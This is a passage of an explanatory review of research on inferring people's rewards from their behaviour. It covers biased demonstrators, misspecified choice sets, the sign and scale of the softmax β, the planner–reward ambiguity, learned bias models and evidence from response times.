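A systematic error is harmful because the observer misreads it. An observer who knows about the bias may even learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events, as well as a softmax agent that foresees its own mistakes. They showed an observer up to 30 steps of behaviour in each of 20 randomly generated environments and measured the probability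 it assigned to the true reward out of 64 candidates.

When the observer knew the exact bias, every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses was more informative than rational behaviour, at least at some strength. Optimists were the most informative. A rational agent next to a dangerous hole steps away from it, whatever rewards lie beyond. An optimist ignores the danger and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which reward is larger.

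In a driving simulator, the observer had to tell apart four possible rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, while those who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if their reward gave enough weight to speed.

| Steps planned ahead | Information about the reward, out of 2 bits |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.8 |
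| 7 | 0.01 |

The comparison makes the biases look somewhat better than they are, because perfectly rational behaviour is a low baseline. Ordinary softmax noise also makes behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour, and in the random environments it ranked third, behind optimism and illusory control.

Chan and colleagues then had the observer treat every biased person as a softmax agent with β = 10. The results were often worse than if the observer had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one example, a short-sighted person in a grid world walks to a nearby reward because a second reward is too far away for them to plan for. An observer that knows the person is short-sighted learns nothing about the distant reward, but one that assumes softmax concludes that the distant reward cannot be much larger than the nearby one, which may be false.

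Some of this harm may come from fixing β at 10, since in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, estimating β partly made up for short-sightedness. In many cases, the observer did much better by assuming the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength, than by assuming softmax. The same was true when the observer assumed that short-sighted people discount steeply but they actually stop planning after a few steps, or the reverse.

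These findings all come from simulated behaviour. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task, so that a robot learns more from them, but they did not test this on real people.

### A wrong set of options

An observer can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) opens with the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because they notice only the flashy packet. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

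Freedman and colleagues simulated people who always picked the best route they knew of across a grid with lava. A robot used the softmax rule to infer how much each person minded lava and long routes, but it had a wrong list of the routes the person was choosing from. The researchers compared its performance with that of a robot that had the right list. Each row of the table summarises 24 trials, and a negative loss means that the wrong list happened to help.

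| Where the best route appears | How the lists differ | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Each has routes the other lacks | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| Only on the robot's list | The robot's list also has all the person's routes | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| Only on the robot's list | The robot's list lacks some of the person's routes | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The typical loss was zero in every row, because the robot usually planned the same route anyway. The high average in the last row comes from a few very large losses. In these cases, the person picked the better of two bad routes, but every alternative on the robot's list was shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot inferred that the person preferred lava and longer routes. This can happen only if the robot's list leaves out a worse route that the person rejected.

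An error in the list can also be harmless on average. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two lists, and the robot is as likely to mistake the first for the second as the second for the first. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average loss is then zero, because an equal gain in one direction cancels every loss in the other.

They suggest using a longer list when in doubt, which makes the disasters less likely. But one of their tests shows that a longer list can also do harm. In that test, people considered only routes that ended at a goal square, because they took "goal" to mean the end of the task. The robot's list also included a route that avoided the lava by never going to the goal. The robot assumed that people had seen this route and rejected it, and the resulting loss was 0.67, well above the average for lists that were merely too long.

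### Where theory and experiment agree

In both the theorems and the simulations, the direction of a demonstrator's mistakes matters more than their number. A softmax observer infers the right optimal policies from a person who errs often but still takes the best action most of the time. It can reach a confident but wrong conclusion when the person makes one consistent mistake, such as never looking more than a few steps ahead.

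Skalse and Abate's theorems show that a tiny flaw in the error model can cause a large error in the inferred reward, which seems to conflict with Hong and colleagues' experiments, where the inferred reward became steadily more accurate as the model did. But the rewards in those experiments had only one unknown parameter, and those in Chan and colleagues' and Freedman and colleagues' simulations had at most a few. Such rewards leave little or no room for the potential shaping and redistribution on which the theorems depend. Both lines of work therefore support using an approximately correct error model when the observer already knows the form of the reward and needs to infer only a few parameters.

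Many modern methods use much more flexible rewards. The Google Maps model, for example, corrects road segments individually, which leaves ample room for shaping. None of these experiments tested whether small modelling errors cause only small errors in a reward function that flexible.

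## Learning the reward and the error model together

If a wrong error model leads to a wrong reward, an obvious remedy is to learn the error model from behaviour too. Rawat and Rust explain that econometricians already try to infer a person's beliefs and discount factor as well as the reward. But econometricians still assume that people do what is best for them given what they know. An observer who also wants to learn how people err has to relax that assumption, and many more explanations then fit the same choices.

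### The sign of β

Even with the softmax rule, choice probabilities depend only on β times the values, so an observer cannot learn the scale or sign of either separately. Suppose three options are worth 2, 1 and 0 to someone with β = 1, who picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. Someone with β = −1 who values them at −2, −1 and 0 picks them at the same rates because the minus signs cancel, although the first person usually gets their best option and the second usually gets their worst.

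In the maximum causal entropy model, the same is true of sequences. Suppose we negate β and every reward, and that this negates every soft value. Each Q-value, which is a reward plus a discounted average of soft values, then changes sign too. The new soft value of a state is

(1/−β) log Σ exp((−β) × (−Q)) = −(1/β) log Σ exp(βQ)

This is the negative of the old soft value, as supposed. Every product βQ is unchanged, so the policy is the same.

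Softmax on optimal Q-values lacks this exact symmetry, because the agent expects to choose optimally later. If we negate all of Ana's rewards and set β to −2, she expects to turn back from an open noodle shop. The walk is then worth 1 to her and the canteen −4.5, so with a negative β she almost always goes to the canteen, unlike the real Ana. But the observer can find another reward that fits the real Ana's behaviour with β = −2, by dividing the log-probabilities by −2 and working back from the resulting Q-values. In both models, the observer has to assume that β is positive.

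### When care varies between situations

Now suppose β is positive but can differ freely between states. In a one-step choice, the log-odds of option a over option b are

log [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = β(s) × [v(s, a) − v(s, b)]

The observer can tell which of two options is better from the sign of their log-odds. With three or more options, the observer can also learn the relative sizes of the gaps in value, because β(s) cancels in the ratio of two log-odds. But they can't learn how much is at stake in a state, because multiplying all its values by any positive number and dividing β(s) by the same number leaves behaviour unchanged. This number can differ between states.

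Suppose Ben chooses among three lunches 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, and among three flats with the same frequencies. In both cases, the gap in reward between the first and second options equals the gap between the second and third. But if Ben's β is a thousand times lower when he chooses a flat, the differences between flats matter a thousand times more to him. An assistant that can help with only one of the two decisions could not tell from his choices which one to help with. If β can also be negative in some states, an observer cannot even infer how Ben ranks the options.

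One solution is to put both stakes into a single choice. If someone offers Ben a better lunch, a better flat or neither, the same β applies to all three options, so it cancels when the log-odds of the flat over neither are divided by those of the lunch over neither. The result is how many times more the better flat matters to him than the better lunch. This fails if Ben pays more attention to one part of the offer than another.

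Another solution is to change β while the reward stays the same. Merker and colleagues' robot asks people to attend to a neglected feature, then fits the old and new demonstrations with a single reward but different values of β. This is possible because the researchers know which feature people were asked to attend to.

### Goals are hard to infer even with unlimited data

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano (2015) imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants, but Christiano considered even this simplified problem wide open.

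The argument starts from the aim of making better decisions than human experts, which requires a model of their mistakes. We usually choose between models by how accurately they predict, but the table already predicts everything, so we need another principle. The obvious candidates may give the wrong answer. For example, if we ask what the human brain is optimised for, the best answer may be reproductive success, which most people don't want a machine to pursue for them.

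Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks such as driving, where people are roughly rational and a simple error model is about right. The argument concerns broader decisions, such as how to design a city or run a company. It does not prove that goal inference is impossible. Christiano thought that progress in cognitive science might solve the problem or show that the question was not well defined.

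### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalized the problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the error model a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The observer knows the policy perfectly and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce it.

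Any reward function can be part of a solution, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and returns the observed policy. The table shows four ways to split Ana's behaviour into a reward and a planner, all of which fit perfectly but get her preferences wrong.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Follows Ana's policy whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She doesn't care what happens |
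| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what Ana does, 0 for anything else | She never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what Ana does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is a mistake |
| Does what Ana's real planner would do with the opposite reward | The negative of her real reward | She wants the opposite of what she really wants |

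The second split resembles the log-policy reward, which also rewards Ana for each step she already takes. The last split generalises the change of sign in β.

Watching Ana in more environments can reduce the ambiguity from potential shaping, but it does not help here, because each of these planners can reproduce whatever she does in any environment. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which implies that whatever a machine does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible. The observer cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits Ana's behavior.

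### Why simplicity may not help

Scientists often deal with competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something. They argue as follows:

1. Applying a planner to its reward gives the policy. A short program can do this, so no split that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
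2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the first three splits in the table. These are therefore almost as simple as any split can be.
3. Reversing a planner and negating its reward also takes only a few lines, so the fourth split is about as simple as the correct one.
4. The correct split is considerably more complex than the policy, so a preference for simplicity favours the wrong ones.

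They prove the first three steps for any programming language in which these operations are short. The fourth is a conjecture, which they support by pointing out that the correct split must include how far every action departs from what the person wants. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, more strongly for chocolate than for wine. The correct split would have to include how much of each price was due to this bias. The first three splits don't need this detail because Ana is always right or always wrong in them. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and that centuries of effort have not produced a simple rule for separating preferences from biases.

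This does not establish the fourth step, because human behaviour is also extremely complex. If the brain pursues goals through an imperfect planner, the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might contain those goals and that planner. The first three splits would then also have to contain them, plus a few extra lines, so the correct split would be the simplest. The brain may not have such separate parts, but this has not been ruled out.

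The third step holds despite this objection. Code that searches for the lowest score is no longer than code that searches for the highest, so an observer who favors simpler explanations has little reason to prefer Ana's real reward to its negative.

Other measures of complexity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the wrong splits. Limiting the complexity of the reward still allows the split with zero reward, and limiting the complexity of the planner still allows the two splits whose planners look only at immediate reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but an observer could still meet this requirement by combining them, using one in some states and another in the rest.

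### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward that observers cannot derive from behaviour. The softmax rule with a positive β is one such assumption. It limits the planner to a single family, and the log-odds then determine the reward up to scale and the usual ambiguities.

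A richer family of planners can include several biases, as in the hand-built models of present bias and false beliefs. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), for example, infers biases in what people attend to when they plan. An observer can compare planners in such a family by how well they predict behaviour across many situations. But planners outside the family may fit equally well with a different reward, so a good fit does not show that the family includes the right planner. Haile and colleagues raised a similar objection to quantal response equilibrium, which can fit behaviour in any single game if the errors are unrestricted.

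People routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, which a machine might be able to adopt. In a later post, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong says that when we treat someone as having preferences, we are taking a stance to find out what they want, not to predict them better.

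Asking people what they want provides more evidence, but statements are also behaviour, so the observer still has to assume something about when people are sincere and know what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people described their values differently depending on the order of the questions.

### Learning a planner from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much could be learned with a few such assumptions. In their example, a student expects a paper to take two weeks, allows a month and still misses the deadline. An observer who attributes this to steep discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. Shah and colleagues wanted to learn the real cause from data.

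They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This is not enough, because a person who always minimises the negative of their reward also plans consistently. They therefore tried two additional assumptions, each with its own algorithm:

- **Known rewards.** The observer knows what the person wants in some tasks. The algorithm learns the planner from those tasks and then uses it to infer the rewards in the others.
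- **Near-optimality.** The observer knows no rewards but assumes that the person plans fairly well. The algorithm first trains a planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent and uses it to make an initial guess at the rewards. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

The planner was a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers approximate repeated applications of the Bellman equation. Its output changes smoothly with its weights and with the reward it takes as input, so the researchers could fit the behaviour by adjusting either one while holding the other fixed.

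They simulated six demonstrators on random 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator was optimal. Of the other five, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident and one underconfident about where its moves would take it, and two were prone to temptation, which only one of them foresaw. Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose its actions by softmax. Each algorithm received 8,000 policies. The first algorithm used 7,000 of them, with their rewards, to learn the planner, and then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000.

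Shah and colleagues then planned optimally with each inferred reward and measured how much true reward the resulting plans earned. The table gives the averages as percentages of the maximum.

| Method | Six noise-free demonstrators | Six noisy demonstrators | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network trained on softmax behaviour | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
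| Planner learned by assuming near-optimality | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact planner, no learning | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the planner gave better results on average than either fixed assumption. The gain over the softmax assumption was largest for the two noisy demonstrators prone to temptation, one who foresaw it and one who didn't. With known rewards, the algorithm earned almost 99% of the maximum for these two, compared with about 76% under the softmax assumption. But for noisy, overconfident demonstrators, it earned slightly less than under the softmax assumption, 79% against 84%.

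The main loss came from using a neural network as the planner. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner earned 98%, while the learned planners earned 87% and 89%. The exact planner also did better than the learned ones on every noiseless biased demonstrator, even though it had the wrong model of their behaviour. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias, and recommended combining data with what researchers already know about human biases.

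The results for noisy demonstrators complicate that conclusion. The exact planner, which behaved as though the demonstrator were nearly perfect, earned only 9% when the demonstrator followed the plain softmax rule, far less than the learned planners. The experiment doesn't show how well an exact planner with a suitable β would have done, which is the most important comparison for anyone deciding whether to replace the softmax rule.

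Shah and colleagues also tried adjusting the planner and the rewards together without first training the planner on optimal behaviour. Acting on the resulting rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum, yet this version predicted behaviour best. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started from near-optimality. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem leads one to expect this failure, since a planner and reward can together fit behaviour very well even when the reward is useless.

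These results come from simple simulations with thousands of complete policies. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people may plan differently in different tasks because they rely on specialised habits and rules of thumb. People may also change over time, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that several well-known methods for learning about people's suboptimality assume a fixed policy. Skalse and Abate expect learned error models to become more accurate but never completely correct.

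### Evidence other than choices

An observer who can see how someone reaches a decision may be able to distinguish between explanations that fit the person's actions equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Alice has a hand that only four tens can beat. Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet, which ends the hand.

Alice may have called because she wants to win money and has worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may have called because she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has guessed from his confidence that he holds the tens. Both explanations fit the call, even though the goals are opposites in this hand. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those odds favor it or Bob.

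This works only if the observer knows what the parts of the program represent. A variable called "probability of winning" might stand for something else. For a person, the observer would have to know what patterns of brain activity represent, which also requires assumptions.

Response times are much easier to collect. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) start from the fact that we can learn nothing about preferences from choice frequencies if the noise can have any distribution. Suppose Ana chooses noodles over the canteen on 60 days out of 100. Noodles might seem better by 1 on those days and worse by 3 on the other 40. The average difference is then −0.6, so she prefers the canteen overall despite choosing it less often.

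In many experiments, people decide faster when the difference between two options is larger. If Ana does too, her canteen choices in this example will be the quick ones. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues proved that noodles must be at least as good on average if

p × F(t | noodles) ≥ (1 − p) × F(t | canteen) for every time t

Here p is the share of noodle choices, and F is the proportion of the choices of each kind that Ana makes within time t. For any time limit t, she must make at least as many noodle choices as canteen choices within it. A choice within the limit means that the difference exceeded some size d, so noodles must seem better by more than d at least as often as they seem worse by more than d. Since this holds for every d, the average difference cannot be negative.

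The test needs no assumption about the shape of the noise. If the noise is symmetric, as in the softmax rule for two options, the test always recovers the correct preference, and response times can also reveal preferences between options the person has never compared. For instance, someone who slowly chooses tea over coffee and quickly chooses tea over juice probably prefers coffee to juice.

But the method assumes that the noise averages to zero, which rules out a consistent bias. Response times help reveal which option seems better to a person, whether or not it is. If Ben always overrates the near café, he will also choose it faster than he would without the bias, and the observer will still infer the wrong preference.

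### Acting without a unique answer

If several explanations remain, an observer can choose one or try to allow for all of them. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that even with the correct error model, many algorithms pick arbitrarily among the rewards that fit. Others use a prior to find a policy that does well on average across those rewards, and the paper shows that the most popular prior is biased. Averaging is less useful when the error model is also unknown, because a reward and its negative average to zero if the observer considers them equally likely.

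*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a more cautious approach to AI systems whose model of the world is unknown. It considers which actions a system might take in a new situation under every explanation consistent with its past behaviour, rather than choosing one explanation. An observer can then rule out some actions if their assumptions limit the possible explanations enough. With no restrictions on the planner, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the observer could not rule out any action in a situation they had not already seen.
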